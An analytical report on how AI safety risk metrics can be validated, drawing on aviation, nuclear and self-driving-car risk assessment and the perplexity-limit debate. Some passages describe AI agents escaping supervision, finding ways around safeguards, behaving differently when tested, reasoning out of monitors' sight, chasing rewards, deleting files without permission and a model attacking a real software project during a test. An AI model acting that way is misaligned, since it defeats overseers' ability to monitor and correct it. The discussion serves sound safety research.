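Aircraft designers also face disasters that are too rare to count in a trial. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, defines a catastrophic failure as one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Each such failure should have an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that this figure comes from a goal of less than one accident per 10 million hours from all of an aircraft's systems. Dividing that total equally among an assumed 100 different failures that could each cause a fatal accident gives one in a billion for each.

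Checking this by observation alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure by the 3/n rule, or about 340 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying continuously. Engineers instead build the estimate from parts they can test. In a fault tree, they start from the disaster and work backwards through everything that could cause it. They add the probabilities of failures when any one would be enough (a good approximation when the probabilities are small) and multiply them when several failures must happen together.

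Suppose an aircraft loses its steering only if two hydraulic pumps fail in the same hour, and each pump fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the probability of losing both is

$$10^{-5}\times10^{-5}=10^{-10}$$

which is ten times better than the target. The manufacturer can check the figure for a single pump by running 100 pumps for about four months without a failure.

The weak point is the assumption of independence. If one pump failure in 100 has a cause that disables both pumps, such as contaminated fluid, the probability of losing both rises to about $10^{-7}$, a hundred times the target. The FAA therefore counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. It also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, almost regardless of its probability.

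The regulator doesn't put much trust in the one-in-a-billion target. Its guidance says that data on component failures are usually too imprecise for accurate estimates, and it allows a calculated value to miss the target by a factor of three. It also says that numerical analysis alone is generally not enough. The regulator considers it infeasible to assign probabilities to pilots' errors. For complex systems that can't be tested exhaustively, it accepts a disciplined process of design and checking as a way to limit mistakes.

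Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, show why this caution is sensible. Flight-control software, which relied on one sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down, and Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond quickly. More precise data on how often the sensor failed wouldn't have corrected that assumption.

### Nuclear risk estimates and their critics

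Nuclear power has a less extreme target. Reactor designers in the United States must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation, according to *Affirmative safety* (2024), and the risk of death from reactor accidents is supposed to stay below 0.1% of certain other risks Americans face.

The methods behind such figures date from the 1975 Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400). As Touzet and colleagues explain, it was the first study to systematically combine fault trees with event trees, which trace what follows an initial failure as each safety system works or fails. Its summary compared the danger from 100 reactors to that from meteorites. In 1978, a review panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis supported the general method but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. In January 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its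 endorsement of the summary and said it didn't regard the overall risk estimate as reliable.

Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. Equipment failures and operators' mistakes had combined in a way that was hard to predict with the older approach, which checked a plant against a short list of severe accidents. Touzet and colleagues say the accident validated the need for the new methods. That seems right, but one accident couldn't validate the numbers. The commission later ordered a new study of five plants, published in 1990. It gave wide ranges of uncertainty and used formal expert elicitation where data were missing.

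Operating experience now provides a rough check. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and three accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) have severely damaged at least five cores. At a rate of one core per 10,000 reactor-years, you would expect two. Three independent accidents would be consistent with that rate, but the tsunami at Fukushima damaged three cores at once, the same failure of independence as with the contaminated hydraulic fluid. The comparison is loose because many of these reactors never had to meet the American target. Still, nuclear engineers can compare their estimates with a record of real accidents, and they revised their methods after each one.

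Touzet and colleagues compared risk modelling in five industries and found that all of them combine estimated probabilities with fixed requirements that apply however unlikely the event is:

| Industry | Use of probabilities | Example of a fixed requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | How often cores are damaged, and with what consequences | The reactor must survive a major break in a coolant pipe |
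| Aviation | How likely and severe each failure is | The aircraft must still climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off |
| Cybersecurity | Expected yearly losses in dollars | Ratings of a weakness's severity that largely ignore how likely an attack is |
| Finance | The loss a bank should exceed on only 5% of days | Banks must withstand a simulated severe recession |
| US Navy submarines | Mainly for new technology, such as lithium-ion batteries | Tests must show that the hull withstands its rated depth |

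The submarine programme is the strictest. Its engineers can't certify a vessel based on a probability, because nobody can verify a probability by observation or measurement.

Touzet and colleagues also want AI developers to combine both approaches, but explain why the second is difficult. A language model has no separate parts, like pumps, that engineers can test individually and then combine in a fault tree. Its uses are too varied for anyone to write a complete and stable list of accidents it must survive. It may also find ways around a safety rule. Touzet and colleagues conclude that the probability of the most severe harms must be zero, so researchers should develop AI systems whose safety they can prove. The other industries don't achieve this, since a reactor that can survive a broken pipe can still melt down for a reason that wasn't on the list.

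Deliberate misuse makes the comparison worse. The FAA guidance leaves sabotage out of the external events that manufacturers must consider, so its one-in-a-billion figure covers only accidents. If two filters each miss 1% of dangerous requests and their misses are independent, only one dangerous request in 10,000 gets past both. But if half of the wordings that fool the first filter also fool the second, one in 200 gets through, and attackers will look for those wordings and share them. Developers can easily measure this overlap by running both filters on the same attacks, but they can't do the same for the model itself, because its unwanted behaviours don't come from separate parts.

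### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the closest of these cases to general-purpose AI, because they too depend on systems that learned from data. Engineers can't trace every decision back to a part with a known failure rate. But the cars do one job, and their crashes are easy to count.

For years, the most widely quoted metric for self-driving cars was how far a test car travelled before its human safety driver took over or the software handed back control. California makes companies report these takeovers every year. A company can improve its figure by testing on easier roads, or by telling its drivers to intervene less, which would make the tests more dangerous. Many takeovers also prevent nothing worse than an awkward turn. In 2022, Cruise reported about one takeover per 96,000 miles in California, and Waymo one per 17,000. The following year, Cruise lost its permit for driverless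 cars there after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked down. One incident is weak evidence about overall crash rates, but the takeover figures did not predict it. The metric also stops being usable once a company removes the safety driver, because there are no such takeovers to count.

Waymo tried to make takeovers more informative by simulating what would have happened without them. In 2020 it reported 18 real and 29 simulated collisions over 6.1 million miles. Counting these collisions comes much closer to measuring harm than counting takeovers, but the simulated ones depend on assumptions about how the car and other road users would have reacted.

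Counting real crashes avoids that problem but takes a lot of driving. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more often than human drivers. Americans were dying at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, so the same arithmetic as the 3/n bound gives

$$\frac{3}{1.09\times10^{-8}}\approx 275\text{ million miles}$$

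A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because that precision requires observing nearly 100 deaths.

Less severe crashes are more common, so companies can compare those sooner. In 2025, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, mostly researchers at Waymo, estimated from 56.7 million miles without a human driver that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same cities. The margin of error was wide because there were so few such crashes. Waymo itself reported reductions of 91% for serious injuries and about 80% for all injuries over the 127 million miles its cars had driven up to September 2025.

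Critics have mostly questioned the human crash rate used in the comparison. Companies must report even minor driverless crashes, but the US road-safety regulator estimates that drivers never report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Waymo's researchers therefore raise the human rate for all injury crashes by a factor of about 1.5. Without this adjustment, the 80% reduction would be about 71%, so most of the reduction doesn't depend on it. For minor crashes, far more human cases go unreported, so the decision to adjust could change the conclusion.

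It is also unclear which human drivers to use for comparison. The average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars with bad brakes, and a city might care more whether a robotaxi is safer than a sober taxi driver in a new car. A 2024 study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re addressed part of this using insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo's cars led to 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models with modern safety features. This suggests old cars explain little of the difference. The study didn't separate out sober or professional drivers, and Waymo took part in both comparisons, so an independent analysis would be more persuasive.

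None of this shows whether driverless cars cause fewer deaths. At the rate RAND used, human drivers would have caused an average of 1.4 deaths over 127 million miles, so neither zero deaths nor three would have been surprising. The lower rate of serious injuries is good evidence that deaths will fall too, but it is still a surrogate, and could be misleading if driverless cars avoided ordinary collisions but occasionally made an unusual mistake at high speed. After a software update, a company also has to argue that miles driven with an earlier version still count.

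Some uses of general-purpose AI resemble driving. A company could count how often a coding agent deletes files without permission per thousand tasks, and compare that rate with the rate for human programmers doing the same work. Misuse has no equivalent of miles driven, because most attempts go unrecorded. Murray and colleagues say there is too little data on harm from AI to validate their risk models by experience, with a partial exception for biological weapons, where the lack of recent attacks puts an upper limit on the risk. That limit is loose, because by the 3/n rule even ten years without an AI-assisted epidemic would be compatible with an average of one every three or four years.

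## What can be claimed when no risk model is accepted?

AI specialists still disagree about which model of failure to use, whereas nearly all aircraft engineers accept one and argue about the numbers in it. It is therefore unclear what to check an AI safety metric against when the harm has never happened.

### Checking a metric against an unproven model

Suppose a developer wants to show that a benchmark tracks the risk of a mass-casualty attack. There are no attacks to count, so the developer builds a risk model that takes the benchmark score as an input and produces an expected number of deaths. The estimate rises with the score only because it was calculated from the score, so the agreement between them isn't evidence that either one tracks the real risk.

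A wrong risk model can also make a poor benchmark look good. If the risk model is that the danger comes from novices asking a chatbot for instructions, a test of how well the chatbot instructs novices will match it. But the real danger might come from trained biologists who use AI agents to plan experiments, and comparing the test with the risk model would not reveal the mistake.

For common harms, observed outcomes eventually break this circularity, but for rare harms that takes too long. If one analyst puts the annual chance of a catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 0.01%, the probability of ten years without the catastrophe is $0.99^{10}$, or 90.4%, under the first estimate and 99.9% under the second. After those ten years, someone who initially found the two estimates equally credible would still give the first a 47.5% chance of being right, even though the estimates differ by a factor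 of 100.

Records of past incidents don't make up for the lack of an accepted risk model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that many AI incident databases rely on voluntary reports. These databases may therefore contain the most publicized events rather than the most likely or most severe ones.

Even when no risk model is accepted, researchers can test some steps of a model separately, as the laboratory trial with novices did. Such a test can show that an assumed step is wrong, but not that the list of steps is complete or how often anyone will attempt them.

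To count as accepted, a risk model needs agreement among specialists on its steps, data for most of those steps, a record of correct predictions, and someone with the authority to settle the remaining disputes. The table compares three kinds of harm on these points. Loss of control means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them and nobody can stop the systems.

| Requirement | Cyberattacks | Biological weapons | Loss of control |
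|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed steps | Largely, from a public catalogue of tactics | For laboratory work, less so for attackers' plans | No |
| Outcome data | Many attacks, few records of AI's part in them | Almost none | None |
| Record of prediction | Roughly right about the direction in 2026, not the timing or methods | One laboratory trial, whose results most forecasters overestimated | None |
| Someone to settle disputes | Nobody yet | Nobody yet | Nobody yet |

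AI differs most from aviation in the last row. Ziosi and colleagues note that the US aviation regulator, not each manufacturer, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

### How much risk modelling companies publish

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in AI and other high-risk industries. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A framework that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%.

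The criteria fall into four groups. The median score was 16% for risk identification, which includes risk modelling, and 17% for risk analysis and evaluation. Copying every best practice in risk analysis and evaluation would have yielded only 39%, the lowest maximum of the four groups, compared with 75% for governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while researchers are still developing the methods for analysing AI risk.

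All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. They often used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. This problem is separate from the lack of a risk model. Even if a perfect model gave a 0.3% chance of disaster, an outsider couldn't tell from most of the companies' documents whether the company should go ahead.

The overall percentages are less informative than these specific gaps because they depend on how the researchers weighted the criteria. They also record only whether a commitment is present, regardless of its quality, and a company may do more in private than it writes down. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, which also develops quantitative risk models, so their standard favours companies that use such models. But a company that rejects numerical modelling would still need some way to say what it considers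 too dangerous, and few of the frameworks had one.

### Loss of control has no baseline

In the cyber models, analysts start from existing crime and estimate how much AI adds. They can't do this for loss of control because the risk without AI is zero by definition, so they have to estimate the whole risk.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI agents carry out a billion tasks a year and try to escape supervision in one task per million. That makes 1,000 attempts a year. If one attempt in 1,000 led to a lasting loss of control, the world could expect one such event a year, and if one in a billion did, one every million years. Developers can measure the rate of attempts, at least roughly, but the estimate depends almost entirely on the chance that an attempt leads to a lasting loss of control, and nobody has data on that chance.

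An AI system's risk may not be a fixed number. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) compares assessing that risk to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running. An AI system might find and exploit a weakness in its safeguards that its developers had missed, whereas a hydraulic pump doesn't look for weaknesses in the backup pump.

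Without an accepted risk model, developers mostly measure misbehaviour in tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reason about what a test is looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Many people would expect the opposite. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use.

Data on ignored warnings are useful for ranking models by how well they respect warnings, but they don't help estimate the chance of a disaster, because no one has shown how ignored warnings relate to losing control of a system. A developer could count serious incidents as precursors, such as Mythos 5's attack on a real software project during a test, but it would still need to know how often precursors lead to catastrophes, which is unknown.

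A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, doesn't remove the difficulty either. Murray and colleagues note that high confidence in the conclusion requires extremely high confidence in every supporting claim. If an argument rests on ten independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. To be 95% sure of the conclusion, a developer would need to be about 99.5% sure of each claim. Ziosi and colleagues add that a safety case can't rule out dangers its writers haven't thought of, so it may create a false sense of safety.

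### Arguing that a model is too weak

Developers still have to make decisions when no risk model is accepted, so they use arguments that don't require a full one. The most convincing, for as long as it remains true, is that an AI system lacks the capabilities needed to cause the harm.

The argument assumes that the testers tried as hard as an attacker would. Ziosi and colleagues warn that evaluators often allow a model fewer attempts, less computing time or worse tools than later users will have. If a model succeeds at a critical task on 2% of attempts, a tester who makes ten attempts will probably see only failures, while an attacker who makes 200 will almost certainly succeed at least once.

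It also needs a test that the model fails. The newsletter Understanding AI uses MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, to show what usually happens to a benchmark. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can score much above 93% without cheating, and companies have stopped reporting their MMLU scores.

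Once a model scores near the maximum on a test, the test can't put an upper limit on the model's ability. Leading models have already reached this point on the main tests in biology and much of the standard testing in cybersecurity. Harder tests can provide a limit for a while, but only if each is close enough to the real task that failing the test is evidence the model can't do the task.

### Comparing a model with existing tools

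A developer can also argue that its model adds little to what people can already do. This has a real advantage over estimating the total risk. If two models would attract the same attackers, making the same number of attempts and doing the same damage per success, then

$$\frac{\text{risk with new model}}{\text{risk with old model}}=\frac{N A P_{\text{new}} D}{N A P_{\text{old}} D}=\frac{P_{\text{new}}}{P_{\text{old}}}$$

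Three of the four factors cancel, including the ones nobody can estimate well, so the developer only has to know how much the new model changes the chance of success, $P$. The argument fails if the new model is cheaper, easier to use or able to run whole attacks by itself, because it would then also change the number of attackers and attempts.

European transport regulators use a similar principle, requiring a new system to introduce no more risk than the best existing one, which is a known standard. According to Ziosi and colleagues, AI companies variously compare a model with human performance, the world at some earlier date, their own previous model or their competitors' models.

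Measuring risk against a moving baseline can hide a steady increase in that risk. If eight releases in a row each raise a risk by 10% over what is already available, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, even though the risk has more than doubled ($1.1^8=2.14$). Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warn that this could weaken standards across the industry.

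Fixing the baseline at one date would expose the accumulation, but it would make the comparison harder every year, since researchers would have to keep estimating what attackers could have done with tools from that date. Any comparison also rests on the assumption that the existing level of risk is tolerable, which critics may dispute.

### Coarse bands

Wisakanto and colleagues propose estimating likelihood and severity in wide bands, such as orders of magnitude, on the grounds that nobody has the data for exact probabilities. Murray and colleagues describe the scheme as a ten-level risk matrix, with severity running from marginal to globally catastrophic. For likelihood, it suggests the formula

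$$P(\text{harmful scenario})=P(\text{capability exists})\times P(\text{misuse}\mid\text{exists})\times P(\text{harm}\mid\text{misuse})$$

The framework puts breadth ahead of precision. Assessors go through a model's capabilities, knowledge and access to tools one at a time, and ask what could go wrong if that attribute were as strong as it plausibly could be while the others stayed the same. They also consider how pairs of attributes might combine. Wisakanto and colleagues defend this as "a mediocre answer to the right question", and it addresses a weakness of tests that cover only a few well-known dangers.

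Multiplying uncertain probabilities quickly widens the range. Suppose the probability that the capability exists is between 0.1 and 1, the probability that someone misuses it in a given year is between 0.001 and 0.01, and the probability that misuse leads to harm is between 0.01 and 0.1. The yearly probability of harm is then between one in a million and one in a thousand.

For comparison, the UK's nuclear industry treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. The invented estimate covers everything between those limits and extends to ten times the upper one. All three factors are unlikely to lie at the same end of their bands. If they are independent and equally likely to be anywhere in their bands on a logarithmic scale, the middle 90% of the range runs from about one in 210,000 to one in 4,700, which still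 doesn't settle whether the risk is acceptable.

Probability bands can settle a decision when the whole range falls on one side of the limit. If even the most optimistic end is unacceptable, a developer doesn't need a better estimate. But this assumes that the assessors chose a band that contains the true value, and even a wide band may not. Bands are less precise than exact probabilities but no better validated, because nobody has compared them with outcomes for catastrophic AI risks.

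### Elicited numbers and their critics

Experts can also give their own ranges, as they did for SaferAI's cyber models. Using these ranges assumes that they usually contain the true value, and it requires a way to combine the estimates of experts who disagree. Suppose four experts put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.01% and a fifth puts it at 5%. The median is 0.01%, but the mean is about 1%, a hundred times higher, almost entirely because of the fifth expert. Both methods are common and easy to defend, since it is reasonable to stop one outlying estimate from deciding the result, but also to count it in case that expert has noticed something important.

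The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that probabilities of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from the records of similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact from physics. Extinction by AI has no comparable record or established theory, so forecasters have only their judgement. A forecaster's good record on elections or wars doesn't show that they can tell a one-in-1,000 risk from a one-in-100 risk. By the 3/n rule, even ruling out a one-in-100 risk would take about 300 comparable questions on which the event didn't happen.

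Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, argue in a 2025 paper on AI risk thresholds in national security that societies already have accepted limits for systems that can kill people, going back to the first risk analyses of nuclear systems. In their view, AI companies and allied safety organisations have replaced established safety methods and terms with vaguer ones, and have set their own risk tolerances by appealing to an arms race and to speculative catastrophes. Their objection concerns who decides how much risk is acceptable, so better forecasting wouldn't answer it.

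Murray and colleagues reply to the general complaint about numbers that explicit estimates make disagreement visible. Two analysts who both call a risk "significant" may find, once they write down figures, that one expects ten successful attacks a year and the other expects 1,000. If they have also estimated each step, they may find that they agree about how often attacks succeed but disagree about how many people will try, so researchers know what to study next. A number can also turn out to be wrong. If a model predicts ten times as much damage from cybercrime and yearly losses don't change, the people who built it have to explain why.

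This is a good defence of the numbers within a model and of totals for frequent harms, but a much weaker one of the probability of a catastrophe, which can't be proved wrong in time to matter. The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, since Narayanan and Kapoor's main target was extinction forecasts and SaferAI has worked mostly on cybercrime. Figures for rare catastrophes might still show where two experts differ, but a regulator who put them into a rule would be treating an opinion as a measurement.

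Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be worthwhile across a range of risk estimates, even if the risk turns out to be negligible. Ziosi and colleagues mention a formal version of this idea, robust decision making, which planners use for climate and disaster risks. Planners test each option against many possible futures and look for one that does acceptably in most of them. A developer might find, for example, that monitoring for misuse is worthwhile whether attacks are rare or common, but that withholding a model is worthwhile only if they are common. People don't have to agree on probabilities to use the method, but they still have to choose which futures to include. Ziosi and colleagues also say its suitability for advanced AI is largely untested.

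### Limits on capability itself

If nobody can say how risky a more capable model would be, developers could agree to stop at a certain level of capability until they can better control such models. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed such a limit in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Eight days later, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted limits that change as safety methods improve, and suggested perplexity, alongside other evaluations, as the measure.

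Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text. Its log-loss, $L$, is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and its perplexity is $e^L$. OpenAI reports $L$, which it calls log-perplexity. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's own code, which corresponds to a typical probability (a geometric mean) of 37% for the correct token. A 2026 model that scored about 0.76, or 47%, began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be.

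The argument for perplexity is that it has remained useful since GPT-2, while ordinary benchmarks saturate within a few years. Pachocki also believes that surprising new abilities come mainly from better pretraining. Unlike the other fallbacks, a limit on loss could therefore take effect before anyone knew which dangerous abilities to test for.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. After pretraining, developers train models further using reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss.

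Kaplan used OpenAI's figures to make the point. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports how the models scored on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

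A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also differed little in loss, although they came out almost three years apart.

Kaplan's objection about gaming applies Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once people aim for it. Companies usually game a benchmark by raising their scores, but here a company near the limit would want its model to look worse at prediction. It could leave out training text that resembles the test text, which might only slightly reduce the model's ability elsewhere. Pachocki's essay hints at how this could work. It says that GPT-2 and GPT-3 predict code too badly, given their training data, for the score to reflect their general ability.

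A limit on loss could also change how companies build models. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, describes Kaplan's worry that developers would rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase its score. In Anthropic's automated tests, models built on larger pretrained models had lower misalignment scores, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 down to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. If those scores reflect real behaviour, the limit could lead companies to build models that behave worse. Kaplan cautions that the larger models may also be better at noticing when they are being tested.

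The two companies disagree less than this exchange might suggest. Pachocki had already listed the omission of later training and the difficulty of comparing companies as weaknesses, and had proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan supports sharing loss figures. He would combine a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. However, the benchmarks in an index saturate, and a company could train a model to do badly on them. An index also measures capability, so it is no closer than loss to measuring risk.

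### What would make perplexity a measure of risk

The scores would first have to mean the same thing at every company. Microsoft showed that this is possible when it ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test data, divided the text into tokens in the same way, and reported a score of 0.819. Companies that divide text differently could report loss per byte instead. All companies would also need test data that nobody could train on or deliberately avoid.

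The spacing of the limits is harder to get right. Some text is inherently unpredictable, so loss has a floor above zero, and nobody knows where it is. Going from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half of the avoidable loss if the floor were 0.60, but two thirds if it were 0.65. Pachocki expects smaller reductions to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the floor, so equally spaced limits could allow larger and larger gains from one limit to the next.

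Loss would then have to predict danger no matter how a company trained the model, which is Prentice's condition for surrogate endpoints applied to AI. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss but very different abilities, which suggests that loss fails this condition. According to Faisal, Kaplan says that loss tends to set a minimum for a model's capabilities but no maximum. A low loss could therefore justify running more tests, but a high loss wouldn't justify skipping them.

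The most testable link between loss and risk may be through monitoring. OpenAI wants the condition for passing the first limit to focus on whether people can monitor a model, which developers currently do partly by reading its written reasoning. Kaplan accepts that stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. This is one reason lower loss might increase risk. Researchers could test it by planting known misbehaviour in models with different losses and measuring how much of it the monitors catch.

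Suppose, with invented numbers, that monitors catch 95% of one kind of misbehavior in a model with a loss of 0.80, and 90% in a model with a loss of 0.76. Researchers could publish a forecast for a loss of 0.70, such as 80%, before anyone trains that model, and repeat the test with different amounts of reinforcement learning. If the forecasts were accurate, they would support using a limit on loss for that one kind of risk. The record of such forecasting is poor so far. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of stopping advanced AI development, observed after OpenAI published its loss curve that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

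Even good forecasts wouldn't determine where to set the limit. Choosing 0.70 over 0.72 means deciding how much missed misbehaviour is tolerable and estimating how much harm it would cause, which requires the missing risk model. Companies could still agree on a number without one, as a convenient place to stop and check, just as people agree on a speed limit without calculating the deaths at every speed. For that purpose, outsiders' ability to verify the number matters more than how precisely it predicts harm. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Pachocki's proposal didn't specify what developers would have to achieve before going further, how anyone would measure it, or who would verify it.

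## Who should have to justify a metric?

When the evidence about a risk is inconclusive, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. That burden combines three duties: producing evidence, for instance by running tests and handing over the results; persuading whoever makes the decision; and losing if the evidence doesn't settle the question. A prosecutor in a criminal trial carries all three, but a rule for AI could assign them to different parties.

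The standard of proof is how strong the evidence has to be. A criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil court usually requires only that a claim be more likely true than not. A rule that makes developers prove safety can therefore be strict or lenient, depending on the standard of proof.

### One ambiguous test

Suppose a model needs extra safeguards if it completes a simulated break-in on more than 5% of attempts. Testers run it 100 times and it succeeds four times. The observed rate is below the limit, but the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 10%, so the test doesn't show whether the model's true success rate is above or below the limit.

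| Rule | Who has to act next | If the result stays unclear | Who pays if that outcome is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer must show the rate is below 5% | Developer | No release without safeguards | The developer and its customers |
| Regulator must show the rate is above 5% | Regulator | Release without safeguards | Victims of attacks |
| Developer must test further, but regulator must show the rate is above 5% | Developer, then regulator | Release without safeguards | Victims of attacks, though less often, because more testing catches more dangerous models |

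Showing that the rate is below 5% would take roughly 1,000 attempts with the same success rate. If the developer loses unclear cases, it has a reason to run the extra attempts. If the regulator loses them, the developer does better by stopping at 100, and the regulator has to fund the remaining attempts and get access to the model. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, make the same point about audits in general: presuming that a company complies, or that it doesn't, also determines who has a reason to disclose evidence.

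Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives the standard of proof from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let $L$ be the cost of releasing a dangerous model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a safe one, and let $O_0$ be the odds, before testing, that the model is dangerous. Releasing the model is worthwhile only if the odds after testing are no higher than $1/L$. The test therefore has to shrink the odds to a fraction

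$$\tau=\frac{1}{L\,O_0}$$

of what they were. If a wrong release is 100 times as costly as a needless delay and the odds start even, $\tau$ is 1/100. Kaur calculates how many prompts a model would have to pass without a single failure to meet that standard, when the question is whether its failure rate is 1% or half that. The answer is 915. For a rate of 0.1% it is 9,204, and for 0.01% it is 92,097.

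This formula puts every result on one side of a line, but the burden of proof still depends on the starting odds, $O_0$. If someone starts from odds of 1 to 100 that the model is dangerous, $\tau$ is 1 and the developer can release the model without any test. Nobody has data that would settle the starting odds for a new model, so whoever picks them largely decides who has to prove what.

### The case for making developers do it

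*Affirmative safety* proposes that developers of high-risk AI show regulators that they are keeping each kind of risk below a limit. Its illustrative limits include 1 in 100,000 for a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. Supporters of this approach rely on four premises, some stronger than others.

The developer creates a risk for people who never agreed to it and would bear most of the harm, so it seems fair to ask the developer for a justification. But attackers who choose to misuse a model also contribute to the risk, as do companies that build products on it, which may add tools the developer never tested. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) puts the burden on whichever institution relies on an inference. In one of its examples, a model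 predicts how long applicants would stay in a job, and an employer treats a low prediction as a sign of poor diligence. Even if the prediction is accurate, the employer has to justify the claim about character because the employer makes it.

The developer also holds most of the information. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, borrows an argument from Judge Weeramantry's dissent in the *Nuclear Tests* case that reversing the burden of proof makes sense because the party that creates a threat may have most of the information about it. The paper adds that developers should fully understand the threat from a product before they sell it. Developers often lack that understanding. OpenAI, for example, underestimated one kind of misbehaviour by a factor of 21, even though it had its own conversations to work with.

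An information gap is a good reason to make developers produce evidence, but not to rule against them in every unclear case, because a court could order them to give access instead. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) proposes a test for such orders, whose first question is whether the party requesting access could prove its claim with what it already has. The counterargument is that a developer that expects to lose an unclear case will look for the evidence itself, whereas an order produces only what someone knows to ask for.

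*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) finds this reasoning behind many proposals and proves a limit on it. A scheme can attract every compliant developer and deter every non-compliant one only if every mixture of two non-compliant models is also non-compliant. A 1% cap on harmful answers meets this condition, because any mixture of two models that exceed the cap also exceeds it. A rule that a model must make equally many mistakes about men and women doesn't, because a mixture of two models with opposite biases can satisfy the rule.

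Developers can usually test most cheaply because they have the model, the computers and the staff. Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, argue that placing the burden on developers is more efficient when systems are new and change quickly, a rule covers few companies, and the expertise is inside those companies. All of these conditions seem to hold for the leading models. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, but concludes that companies racing to sell products shouldn't decide whether those products are safe. These views can both be right, because developers can run the tests while others judge the results.

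Finally, manufacturers in other hazardous industries already have this duty. Besides reactors and aircraft, *Affirmative safety* cites infant cribs and electronic safety systems. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) contrasts aviation, where people presume a system is invalid until someone demonstrates otherwise, with AI, where they assume a deployment is fine until something goes wrong. The precedent is weaker for AI because aircraft engineers have an accepted account of how aircraft fail, so they know how to produce the evidence their regulators ask for.

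I think the premises make a strong case for the duty to produce evidence about a model.

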